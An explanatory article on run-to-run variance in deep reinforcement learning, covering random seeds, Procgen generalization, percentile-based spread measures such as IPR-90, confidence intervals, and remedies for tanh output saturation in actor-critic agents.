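# Run-to-run variance and unstable generalization in deep reinforcement learning

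## Agents, training runs and random seeds

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks, and its agents have learned to play Go and Atari games and to control robots. Run-to-run variance is the spread in results among agents trained with the same code and settings but different random numbers. Two such agents can end up with quite different scores, even when trained on the same machine. They can also generalize differently, so agents with matching training scores may behave differently in situations that training did not include.

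Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that run-to-run variance makes results harder for other groups to reproduce, comparisons between algorithms unfair, and tuning more difficult. It is also a safety risk wherever an agent learns while deployed, because a bad run then does damage in the real world.

### How an agent learns

Descriptions of reinforcement learning usually start with an agent and an environment, as in *Part 1*, the opening chapter of OpenAI's online introduction to the field. At each step the agent receives an observation (such as the pixels of a game screen or the joint angles of a robot), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. The environment changes in response to the action and sometimes on its own. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network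 usually computes the policy, so the policy's behavior depends on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A policy may give one fixed action for each observation, or it may give probabilities from which the program draws an action at random.

An episode is one play-through, from a starting position to an ending such as a win, a death or a time limit. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, and training aims to find a policy with the highest possible average return. Many algorithms internally use a discounted return, which multiplies a reward *k* steps away by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. Discounting slightly favors quicker routes. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17.

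Training is a loop. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program records what happens. An update rule then changes the policy's weights to make actions that led to high return more likely, and the updated policy produces the next batch of data. This can continue for hundreds of millions of steps.

A reinforcement learning agent learns from data produced by its own behavior. A classifier trained on photographs, by contrast, works through a dataset assembled beforehand, and a wrong guess about one photograph doesn't affect which one comes next. Small early differences between two agents can grow, because an agent that stumbles on the reward early soon has many examples of success to learn from, while one that doesn't may spend a long time learning from failures.

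Four update rules recur in research on variance. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to predict the return from each possible action, using random samples from a large store of past steps. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly and limits how far each update can move it. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is designed to do the same with a simpler penalty or cut-off, and collects fresh data with the current policy before each update. SAC (soft actor-critic) alternates between updating the policy and updating networks that estimate expected return. Though none of these rules is new, Tanaka and Mahmood used DQN, PPO and SAC, among others, in their 2026 experiments.

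### What a seed controls

A run is one complete training of an agent, from untrained network to finished policy. Training uses random numbers throughout, which a computer generates with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence of random numbers.

*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) identifies the sources of randomness in DQN. The network's initial weights are random. Early in training, the agent explores by taking only random actions, and their share then falls to one in ten over the first million frames. The program samples past steps at random from the replay buffer to form each minibatch. The environment may also be random. In newer versions of the Atari test suite, for example, the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time instead of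 using the one the agent chose.

Nagarajan and colleagues gave each of these sources of chance its own random number generator and seed. Other programs use one seed for several sources. In *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), a single training seed fixes the initial weights, the order in which the agent visits its training maps, and the random draws used to choose its actions. "Five seeds" can therefore mean somewhat different things in two papers, so it helps to check which sources each experiment varied.

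Fixing the seed does not remove all randomness. Graphics processors can introduce tiny differences in arithmetic, and timing can also vary between runs. Researchers who train robots in the simulator Gazebo often connect it to the learning program through messaging software. The messaging delays vary, so an action may take effect several physics steps later in one run than in another. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, removed the messaging layer by running the simulator and learner in a single process, then tested whether the seed fully determined a run.

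Ten runs each used PPO to train an agent on a hover task for half a million steps, saving a checkpoint (a copy of the policy's weights) every 50,000 steps. The five runs with the same seed had identical weights at every checkpoint and the same final return, 18.43. The five runs with different seeds had a mean final return of 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7% of the mean, and no two checkpoints matched. The environment's own seed was the same in all ten runs, and every agent was tested on the same 20 episodes, so the spread came only from the learning program's random numbers.

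The five equal-seed runs contain the information of one run, so "18.43 ± 0.00" is a very precise measurement of a single outcome that could be mistaken for a very precise measurement of how well PPO learns to hover. Nagarajan and colleagues distinguish replicability, which means repeating an experiment exactly and getting the same numbers, from reproducibility, which means repeating it with minor differences and reaching the same qualitative result. A fixed seed helps with replicability. It lets a researcher rerun a strange failure and inspect it, and Reveron-Fonseca also reports that rerunning a seed reproduced the weights bit for bit. But researchers can learn what other seeds would give only by running them. A seed that happens to give good results can't be relied on to do so after a change to the program, because the same sequence of random numbers can then affect different decisions.

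### Four kinds of variation

Scores in deep reinforcement learning vary for several reasons, and papers do not always distinguish them. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) proposed separate measures for variation across runs, across time within a run, and across repeated episodes of a finished policy. They add that variation across runs may include differences in settings, depending on what the experimenter holds constant. It helps to treat differences in settings as a fourth source of variation.

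Run-to-run variance is the difference in results between training runs that use the same code and settings but different random numbers. The 1.27 from the hover task is an example.

Within a single run, an agent's performance can vary from one checkpoint to the next as its weights change. Nagarajan and colleagues tested one DQN agent on the Atari game Breakout every 250,000 training steps. Each test used the same starting position and had no randomness, but the score still jumped sharply between tests. *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) reports similar instability in training teams of agents. Under noisy observations or a changing team, return kept fluctuating and no single checkpoint had cleanly converged. The score a paper reports can therefore depend on which checkpoint it uses. In one group of five Breakout runs that differed only in their exploration seeds, the best checkpoints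 averaged 148.6 points and the final ones 126.9.

**Between episodes of one trained agent.** Here the weights are frozen, and the score varies because the starting position, the environment's random events or the policy's own random draws vary. Reveron-Fonseca measured this directly. The task was a small grid world in which the agent has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball, and sees only a five-by-five patch in front of it. After training 60 agents, Reveron-Fonseca replayed each one three more times on the same maps with new random draws, and split every outcome into parts:

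outcome = overall average + effect of the seed + effect of the map + effect of that seed on that map + noise

The split shows what extra testing can buy. Suppose an experimenter averages over *S* training seeds, *M* maps that all the agents share, and *R* replays of each map. The variance of that average is

σ²(seed)/*S* + σ²(seed × map)/(*S·M*) + σ²(noise)/(*S·M·R*)

Testing on more maps and with more replays shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. Ten thousand test episodes of a single agent will establish that agent's score almost exactly, but they provide very little information about the score of an agent trained with a different seed.

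Conversely, test noise can be mistaken for a difference between runs. Reveron-Fonseca tried a common yes-or-no measure that counts a run as having "acquired" the task once its success rate clears a threshold at two checkpoints in a row. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance in the results, so many apparent differences in whether runs had learned the task were mostly noise.

Results can vary greatly between hyperparameter settings, the choices a person makes before training starts, such as the size of the network or of each weight update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports that PPO, trained on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, got an average return of 2,790 over five runs with a small policy network and 61 with a larger one. A researcher can act on that difference by choosing the small network, but can't choose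 a good draw of random numbers in advance. The effects of settings and seeds are easiest to confuse during tuning. If a researcher tries twenty settings with one run each and keeps the best, it may be a good setting or an average one with a lucky seed.

Separating them requires several seeds per setting. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports the variance among seeds within each configuration, averaged over configurations. Across four environments and four algorithms, this average ranged from 0.0012 to 0.0056, which corresponds to standard deviations of roughly 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points in success rate. Those agents learned offline from recorded data, which their own actions did not affect, so the figures are a poor guide to agents that gather their own experience.

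### Levels from a generator: CoinRun and Maze

To test how an agent handles new situations, researchers need a supply of them. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a benchmark of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. The program varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. The agent sees a 64×64-pixel color image and picks one of 15 actions.

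In CoinRun, a platform game, the character starts at the far left of the level and a coin sits at the far right, with saws, pacing enemies and chasms in between. Collecting the coin gives the only reward. The crates, the obstacles, and the number and type of platform sections vary between levels. In Maze, the player is a mouse that must find one piece of cheese, the only source of reward, in mazes from 3×3 to 25×25 cells.

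Raw scores in these games can overstate how much an agent has learned. A successful CoinRun episode earns 10 points, but a policy trained with its observations blanked out averages about 5. Cobbe and colleagues therefore rescale returns so that the blind policy's score becomes 0 and the maximum becomes 1, which turns a CoinRun score of 8 into 0.6.

Each level has its own number, which is confusingly also called a seed. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019), the original CoinRun paper, describes a generator that accepts 2³² different numbers and always builds the same level from the same number. The level number is separate from the seed that governs training, although an experimenter can link the two. In one experiment, Cobbe and colleagues drew a new set of training levels for each of five repeats, so the spread among repeats partly reflected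 which levels were drawn. In another, they used the same 500 levels for all repeats, which removed that source of variation.

The standard Procgen test trains an agent on 500 levels (200 in the easy version) and scores it on levels drawn from the generator's whole range. The generalization gap is the average score on the training levels minus the average on unseen ones, and a large gap is a sign of overfitting to the training levels. These unseen levels are of the same kind as the training levels, but a CoinRun level with the coin somewhere in the middle would be out of distribution, meaning a kind of situation the training environment never produces.

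### Underspecification

Because the coin is always at the far right during training, an agent that has learned to seek the coin and an agent that has learned to run to the right-hand end of the level can earn the same reward, and the reward doesn't favor either. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. For example, *x* + *y* = 10 has infinitely many solutions.

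D'Amour and colleagues studied supervised learning tasks such as image recognition and medical prediction, but the definition carries over if return replaces predictive accuracy. They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favor the wrong solution. They argue that this more familiar failure should produce the same defect in two identically trained models. When the problem is underspecification, the models can disagree, and changing the random seed may be enough to change which solution training produces.

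## How much return differs between identical training runs

Five runs, as in the hover experiment, are enough to calculate a standard deviation but too few to tell whether most runs cluster around an average or some succeed and others fail outright. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on every one of 59 simulated control tasks, for 11,800 runs in all, and changed only the random seed within each set of 100.

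Forty-eight of the tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where an agent might swing up a pendulum, balance a pole on a cart or make a simulated dog trot. The other 11, which include Hopper, are standard tasks built on the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run 1 million, with at most 1,000 steps per episode. A run's score was its average return over every episode of training, so a run that learned late scored lower than one that reached the same level early.

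This scoring method also removes most of the noise between episodes. A PPO run on a Control Suite task contains about 10,000 episodes, so luck in single episodes largely cancels out, and the remaining variation is mostly between runs.

### Three shapes of distribution

Tanaka and Mahmood drew a histogram of the 100 scores for each algorithm and task. Some histograms were roughly normal bell curves, some had two peaks, and the rest had a single peak with a long tail on one side, which means that most runs did about equally well and a minority did much worse or much better.

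Only about 32% of the results passed the Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether a sample departs from a normal distribution by more than chance would explain. The true share of normal distributions is probably lower, because passing means only that 100 scores gave no significant evidence against normality.

The two-peaked shape matters most in practice. In the task pendulum-swingup, the agent observes three numbers and controls one motor to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. Even on this small task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, with scores near zero, while the others formed a separate group of successes. An average score doesn't show this risk of failure, which is useful to know before training a single agent on the task.

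The same shapes appear in other small problems. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows the results of 250 DQN runs for each of several settings, and many of the distributions are skewed or two-peaked. In Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, one step size produced a group of good runs and a long tail of bad ones. An experimenter who tried three seeds would most likely get three good runs and report their average, with no sign that the algorithm was unstable. In Mountain Car, at least one run was so bad and so rare that it can't be seen in the plotted curve.

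Runs can differ widely even without a neural network. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) ran 30 agents in a simple maze using Expected Sarsa, an older algorithm, with its estimates stored in a table. The best and worst agents performed very differently. Patterson and colleagues compare these learning curves with data from ten real rats in a water maze, which also varied a great deal, and suggest thinking of an algorithm as a subspecies and each trained agent as one animal. On that analogy, a single agent is not enough to characterize an algorithm.

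### Spread and confidence intervals

Research papers often put a "±" after an average score or a shaded band around a learning curve. Either may show a standard deviation, which measures how far runs lie from their average, or a standard error or confidence interval, which measures how precisely the average has been estimated. Tanaka and Mahmood complain that many studies give only a standard error or confidence interval, which readers can easily mistake for a standard deviation.

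An invented example with round numbers makes the difference plain. Suppose that 30 of 100 runs score 0 and the other 70 score 800. The mean is 0.7 × 800 = 560, a score that no run achieved. The standard deviation is

800 × √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 367

so a band of one standard deviation on each side of the mean stretches from 193 to 927. The band misses every failed run, and its upper end is higher than the best run. In the real pendulum-swingup results, too, the one-standard-deviation band left out the group of failures near zero.

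The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 367/√100 ≈ 37. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 488 to 632. This interval is a sound estimate of the average, but none of the 100 runs falls inside it.

Now suppose that the experimenter trains 10,000 agents and the same proportion fails:

| Illustration: 30% of runs score 0, 70% score 800 | 100 runs | 10,000 runs |
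|---|---|---|
| Mean | 560 | 560 |
| Standard deviation | 367 | 367 |
| Standard error | 37 | 3.7 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 488 to 632 | 553 to 567 |
| Share of runs that fail | 30% | 30% |

The confidence interval is now only 14 points wide, but the next agent is just as likely to fail as before. A narrow interval can therefore result from similar returns across runs or simply from a large number of runs.

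*CRAX* (2026) shows with real agents how the confidence interval narrows as runs are added. CRAX is a benchmark in which simulated robots must earn reward while keeping a separate quantity, such as contact with hazards, below a limit. The paper reports results for eight algorithms on eight tasks, with 20 seeds each. The 95% confidence interval extended on average about 90% of the mean in each direction with two runs, 40% with three, and 22% with five. The agents still varied as much, but more runs gave a more precise estimate of the mean. On the hardest tasks the interval still extended about 30% after 20 runs, because an agent occasionally failed to learn a useful policy.

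A small sample can also understate the variation between runs. On two CRAX tasks, reaching with a robot arm and pushing a block, the interval was narrower after three runs than after 20, because the first three happened to have similar returns and the next 17 differed from them. In the invented example, the chance that three runs all succeed is 0.7³, or about 34%. An experimenter would then report a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of zero.

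### IPR-90

The standard deviation works best when scores follow a bell curve, and most of the scores in the 59-task survey did not. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore propose a measure based on percentiles, which makes no assumption about the shape. They call it the min-max IPR-90, where IPR stands for inter-percentile range:

IPR-90 = 100% × (*P*₉₅ − *P*₅) / (*M* − *m*)

Here *P*₉₅ and *P*₅ are the scores at the 95th and 5th percentiles of the runs, and *M* and *m* are the highest and lowest scores for the task. An IPR-90 of 25% means that the 95th and 5th percentile scores differ by a quarter of the task's score range. In the invented example, where scores range from 0 to 1,000, the IPR-90 is 80% whether the experimenter trains 100 agents or 10,000.

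Dividing by the task's scale allows comparison between tasks, but the scale is fixed for only some of them. Returns in the Control Suite range from 0 to 1,000 by design. The 11 MuJoCo tasks have no such limits, so Tanaka and Mahmood used the lowest and highest returns they saw in any of their experiments. If someone later adds a much better algorithm to the comparison, the scale for those tasks will widen, and every existing IPR-90 on them will fall even though the runs are the same.

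The 90% range is a compromise. The full range from worst to best would depend on two extreme runs, and a narrower range would leave out many of the failures that make variance a risk. Tanaka and Mahmood concede that the number has no theoretical basis. The IPR-90 also misses rare failures. If only 4 runs in 100 fail, the 5th-percentile run is a success, and the failures have no effect on the result.

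A further limit is the number of runs. For a smooth distribution and many runs, the estimate of the percentile at fraction *q* has a variance of about

*q*(1 − *q*) / (*n f*²)

where *n* is the number of runs and *f* is the density of scores at that percentile. In a thin tail *f* is small, so the estimate is least precise where failures are rare. With 100 runs, the fifth-lowest score typically sits somewhere between the true 3rd and 7th percentiles. With five runs, even the full distance from worst to best covers on average only two-thirds of the distribution, so an IPR-90 calculated from five runs will usually be too small.

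Patterson and colleagues suggest a more careful tool, the tolerance interval, which is a range meant to contain a chosen share of all possible runs with a stated level of confidence. It widens when there are few runs. Tanaka and Mahmood accept that it is more rigorous but find it harder to interpret. They argue that IPR-90 still describes the observed spread better than a standard deviation when there are few runs. They also say that IPR-90 suits large language models less well, because a single training run costs so much.

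### Averages for six algorithms

Tanaka and Mahmood next compared four algorithms on the Control Suite, with 100 runs per task: PPO, SAC, TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2. TD-MPC learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. They also ran DQN and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, 100 times each on five Atari games: BattleZone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert.

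| Algorithm | Tasks in the average | Steps per run | IPR-90 over the whole run | IPR-90 over the final steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21 control tasks | 10 million | 29% | 33% |
| SAC | 21 control tasks | 1 million | 20% | 25% |
| TD-MPC | 21 control tasks | 500,000 | 12% | 11% |
| TD-MPC2 | 21 control tasks | 500,000 | 18% | 17% |
| DQN | 5 Atari games | 50 million | 17% | 24% |
| Rainbow | 5 Atari games | 50 million | 14% | 21% |

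The "final steps" are the last 100,000 for the control tasks and the last 500,000 for Atari. For PPO, SAC, DQN and Rainbow, the differences between runs grew toward the end of training. This suggests that the spread isn't only due to some runs learning more slowly and then catching up, since the differences should then have shrunk. Training beyond the number of steps the experimenters had set might still have closed the gap.

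The control averages cover only 21 of the 48 Control Suite tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood dropped the other 27 because, on each, at least one of the four algorithms scored below 200 out of 1,000 even in its 95th-percentile run. When nearly every run fails, the scores are close to zero and the IPR-90 is tiny, so including those tasks would have rewarded algorithms for failing consistently. PPO fell below the 200-point threshold on 26 tasks, SAC on 24, TD-MPC2 on 19 and TD-MPC on 17.

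Because of the exclusion, the averages cover only tasks on which all four algorithms made some progress. This does not seem to explain the ranking. When Tanaka and Mahmood instead averaged each algorithm over all the tasks on which it passed the threshold, the figures were 28% for PPO, 19% for SAC, 13% for TD-MPC and 18% for TD-MPC2.

Besides being consistent, TD-MPC scored higher than PPO and SAC with far fewer training steps. Its median run averaged 40% of the scale over all 48 tasks, against 29% for PPO and 26% for SAC. An average over tasks can still hide bad runs on a single task. On walker-stand, in which a two-legged robot has to stay upright, PPO's runs ranged from about 200 to 900, while both versions of TD-MPC varied very little. But on a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards, TD-MPC2's 5th-percentile run failed.

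In the Atari games, Rainbow clearly outperformed DQN despite the spread between runs. Rainbow's 5th-percentile run averaged 49% of the scale, while DQN's 95th-percentile run averaged only 28%. High run-to-run variance makes a comparison unreliable when two algorithms perform similarly, but these two were far apart. Rainbow did not make training much more consistent, since its IPR-90 was only about three points lower than DQN's.

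For comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood measured the same quantity in supervised learning. They trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, classify small photographs and detect objects in larger ones, again 100 times per task. The largest IPR-90 was 5%, which they adopt as a reasonable ceiling. Even TD-MPC, the most consistent of the six algorithms, had more than twice that spread.

The comparison is loose because image classifiers on standard datasets usually finish near the top of their accuracy scale, which leaves little room for differences, while the agents' scores were mostly in the middle or lower part of theirs. But none of the supervised runs collapsed, and even TD-MPC's 95th-percentile run did not score above 200 on about a third of the Control Suite. The gap in reliability is probably real, but 5% and 12% are too precise a measure of it.

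### Plotting whole runs

The usual learning curve has the same weakness as the mean of 560. It plots the average return of all the runs at each point in training, with a shaded band around the line. When some runs succeed and others stay at zero, the line falls between the two groups and does not match the progress of any single run.

Tanaka and Mahmood's alternative, run-wise percentile highlighting, ranks the runs by overall score, then draws the curves of the 5th-, 50th- and 95th-percentile runs boldly and the rest faintly. Each curve shows one real agent's history, so a reader can see whether a poor run learned slowly, learned and then collapsed, or never learned.

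They compared it with the functional boxplot, an established method that shades the region covered by the most central half of the curves. The boxplot handles skewed results better than a mean with error bars. But it builds its band from the highest and lowest values at each moment, so the band's edges can again combine values from several runs, and it takes more computation and explanation. With the standard error, the bands in Tanaka and Mahmood's plots were often too thin to see, which hid that the TD-MPC algorithms varied less than PPO and SAC.

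### Earlier evidence from Atari

Researchers had criticized single averages well before this. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained agents on five Atari games with PPO and two related algorithms, A2C and ACKTR, using ten seeds for each combination of game and algorithm. Each trained agent then played its game 100 times, so they could examine the spread between agents separately from the spread between one agent's repeated plays.

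The share of variation that came from the training seed, rather than from the episode, differed from case to case. For one set of agents, all ten seeds produced much the same distribution of scores, and the scores varied mainly between episodes. Anyone who sampled only a few episodes per agent could have mistaken this variation for a difference between seeds. In Space Invaders, the scores had two peaks only when Clary and colleagues pooled all ten agents. In Q*bert, the scores of single A2C agents had two peaks, because the same frozen network tended to do either well or badly in a given episode. PPO and ACKTR agents did not show this pattern in Q*bert, so the game itself was probably not the cause.

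The A2C agents averaged 2,425 points in Q*bert, with a standard error of 54, but scores near that average were among the least common. In Breakout, they averaged 209 with a standard error of 3, although individual scores covered almost the whole range possible in the first level. If that standard error was calculated from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation was about 100 points, and the calculation treated the games as independent even though they came from only ten trained agents.

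Clary and colleagues concluded that researchers should publish the distribution of scores, and they warned against picking an agent by its best result. The highest single score tends to come from the agent whose scores vary most. Their results can't be compared directly with those of the 2026 survey, which averaged scores over training instead of testing finished agents. Ten seeds were also too few to show much about rare failures. They did show that an average with a small error can be a score that agents rarely get, and Tanaka and Mahmood later found the equivalent between training runs.

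### Smaller differences in offline learning

Some measurements show little spread between seeds. *Beyond Success Rates* trained offline goal-conditioned agents, which receive a target, such as a place in a maze or a position for a cube, as part of their input. It tested 64 hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and environment, with five seeds per setting. It describes the variance between seeds as small and concludes that seed noise did not explain the differences between settings. A small variance is plausible here because an agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't make its own data worse.

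The offline agents' standard deviations of roughly 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points in success rate are well below PPO's average of 11 in the Control Suite, also on a scale of 0 to 100. But they are about the same as the averages for SAC (6.6), TD-MPC2 (6.3) and TD-MPC (4.0). By this comparison, the offline agents were about as consistent as the steadier online ones.

Some features of the experiment also lower the figures. The average includes all 64 settings, good and bad, and some algorithms did badly on some tasks in every setting. For example, the CRL algorithm's best setting for the Scene task succeeded only 19% of the time. Agents that nearly always fail have similar scores, which is why Tanaka and Mahmood left out their 27 tasks.

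Test noise should raise the measured variance between seeds, but the reported variances seem too low for the ten evaluation episodes the paper lists per configuration. Even if every seed produced an identical agent that succeeded 80% of the time, success rates over ten independent episodes would have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.016. In the medium-sized maze, where the best settings succeeded about that often, the reported average variances were no higher than 0.0041. Perhaps each score combined more episodes than the paper lists, or the episodes were not independent.

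These runs were only partly independent. Training ran in four phases, and at the start of each phase after the first, every setting and seed restarted from one shared checkpoint, taken from a typical run of the best setting so far. From then on, the five seeds differed only in which recorded data they sampled and which goals they attached to it. The published variances come from the end of the fourth phase, so they leave out differences that would have built up between separate runs during the first three.

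## Why runs diverge, and what narrows the spread

When agents gather their own data, a small difference between two runs can grow into a large one.

### The feedback loop

Suppose two runs are identical until the program samples different past steps for one early update. The update leaves the two networks with slightly different weights. At some later observation, the difference is large enough that one agent moves left and the other right. The agents now visit different parts of the environment and record different data, so their next updates differ more than the first did. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect.

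Rare rewards make the loop especially strong. Imagine a task in which the only reward is for reaching a hidden object, and an untrained agent stumbles on it in 1% of episodes. The chance that a run has still not seen the reward after 200 episodes is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

If the agents learned nothing, another 27% of runs would have seen the reward once and 60% at least twice. But agents do learn, so a run that finds the object in episode 10 is more likely to find it again, while an unlucky run's chances may stay at 1% because all its data look equally bad.

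Nagarajan and colleagues measured how much each source of randomness contributes to the spread. They trained DQN on Breakout for 20 million steps, varying one source at a time and holding everything else fixed, with five runs per source.

| What differed between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation of final scores, % of mean | Standard deviation at each run's best checkpoint, % of mean |
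|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Sampling of past steps | 132.8 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Random repeats of actions by the game | 29.0 | 37.7 | 26.0 |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 43.6 | 23.6 |

The graphics processor result shows that tiny rounding differences are enough to start the loop. The five agents played the same game with the same initial weights and exploratory actions, and the rounding differences took tens of thousands of steps to change any agent's actions. By the end of training, the standard deviation of their scores was 12% of the mean. Deterministic arithmetic removes this source of variance on any one machine, but Nagarajan and colleagues got a different learning curve when they ran the same deterministic program on a second machine with a different processor and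 software versions.

The ranking of the sources is much less certain. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation with five runs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. Sampling of past steps had the smallest effect on final scores but one of the larger effects at the best checkpoints, where a single network briefly scored over 200. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the spread of final scores differed between initial weights and processor rounding, but only at a lenient 10% significance level. They conclude that controlling even some of the sources can reduce variance.

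An experiment on language models gives a reason to doubt that fixing only one source of randomness would narrow the spread much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models with 300 million parameters in each condition and compared their final loss (prediction error). The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights differed, 0.0072 when only the order of the data differed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources had contributed variance independently, the standard deviation with both would have been about √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105. Either source alone produced nearly the full spread, so fixing the other would have reduced it only slightly.

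These models learned from a fixed body of text, so neural network training can amplify small differences even when a model's behavior doesn't affect its training data. Reinforcement learning adds another source of divergence, because the agent's behavior affects the data it learns from.

### Ruling out suspects

If almost any small difference can make runs diverge, it may be more useful to ask why some runs recover from a bad start and others don't. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) studied this question in DrQ-v2, an agent that learns to control simulated robots from camera images. In this actor-critic agent, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts the return that will follow each action. Training shifts the actor toward actions that the critic rates more highly.

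Bjorck and colleagues picked the five Control Suite tasks on which the agent's results varied most relative to their average, and trained 40 agents on each for 1,000 episodes. On some tasks, a few runs that failed early and never recovered produced most of the variance. In the walking task, the mean score was 769 and the standard deviation was 350. If one run in five scored 0 and the others scored 960, those few failures would be enough to produce a similar spread, with a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of 384.

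Bjorck and colleagues tested whether runs diverge because some have an unlucky start. They prepared ten starting points, each with its own initial weights and first batch of random experience, and launched two runs from each, with all later randomness independent. If some starting points were better than others, the two runs in a pair should have tended to do well or badly together, but their scores barely correlated. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a modest correlation, though the result does not fit the idea that bad initial weights doom a run.

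Initial weights can make runs diverge without determining which run will do well, so this result is compatible with the Breakout experiment, where initial weights produced the largest spread in final scores. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that changing the weights is enough to make runs diverge, even with all the other random numbers fixed. Bjorck and colleagues tested whether particular weights lead to good results when everything else varies.

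Bjorck and colleagues considered whether only very precise behavior earned any reward in these tasks. They replaced a growing share of trained agents' actions with random ones. The average reward fell gradually, which suggests that a partly competent agent would still earn some reward to learn from. They also checked that the noise from testing each agent on only ten episodes was small compared with the differences between runs.

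Poor vision could also make results vary between runs, since an agent can't learn to walk if it can't make sense of the image, and it can't collect useful images until it moves sensibly. To test this, Bjorck and colleagues started some runs with image-processing weights from an earlier, successful run. In others they added a training objective early on to improve the visual features. The average standard deviation over the five tasks was 181 for the ordinary agent and between 174 and 220 for the four variants, so poor vision was probably not the main problem.

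### Saturated outputs

The failed runs had something else in common. A robot's motor accepts commands between −1 and 1, so the agent passes the actor's raw output *x* through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into that range. The program then adds a little random noise for exploration. To improve the actor, training has to work out how a small change in the weights would change the action, and this calculation includes the slope of tanh:

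slope = 1 − tanh²(*x*)

| Raw output *x* | Action, tanh(*x*) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.0099 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.00018 |
| 10 | almost exactly 1 | 0.000000008 |

When the raw output is large, the action is stuck near full force in one direction, and the slope is nearly zero. The actor's weights then get almost no signal from the critic, even if the critic correctly predicts that a gentler action would be better. In the walking task, Bjorck and colleagues found that all runs seemed to start in this saturated state. Most escaped and then improved steadily, but in the failed runs the average action size stayed near 1 throughout training.

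Because the noise is added after the tanh, the stuck agents still tried varied actions. They had data to learn from, but the gradient vanished before reaching the actor's weights.

### Remedies for saturation

Bjorck and colleagues tried several ways to keep the raw outputs small. The most effective was penultimate normalization, which takes the list of numbers entering the network's last layer and divides it by its length:

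normalized features = features / ‖features‖

The last layer then always receives an input of length 1, so its output can't explode unless its own weights do. They also tried adding a small penalty on large raw outputs to the training objective, as well as several standard techniques from other areas of deep learning. The table gives averages over the same five tasks for some of these methods.

| Change to the agent | Mean score | Standard deviation | Standard deviation, walking task only |
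|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 181 | 350 |
| Penalty on large raw outputs | 468 | 100 | 15 |
| Penultimate normalization, actor only | 478 | 84 | 8 |
| Penultimate normalization, actor and critic | 568 | 92 | 7 |
| Layer normalization | 507 | 142 | 14 |
| Normalization of the actor's output itself | 438 | 85 | 17 |
| Spectral normalization | 279 | 105 | 128 |
| Limit on gradient size (threshold 1) | 351 | 188 | 425 |
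| Gradual increase of the learning rate | 384 | 169 | 423 |

Layer normalization rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard spread, and spectral normalization limits how much a layer can magnify its input. Spectral normalization reduced the standard deviation across runs partly by making the agents worse. Normalizing the actor's output also gave a low spread across runs, but the mean score on acrobot, a two-link pendulum the agent must swing up, was 13, compared with 122 for the unmodified agent.

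Bjorck and colleagues then combined penultimate normalization, the penalty and the early visual training, and ran the result 40 times on each of the five tasks. The mean rose from 405 to 594 and the standard deviation fell from 181 to 82. In the walking task, the standard deviation fell from 350 to 6. Over a wider set of 21 tasks, 16 of them new, the average standard deviation fell by more than half. Results were worse on two tasks, running as a cheetah and walking on four legs, though Bjorck and colleagues suggest retuning could help.

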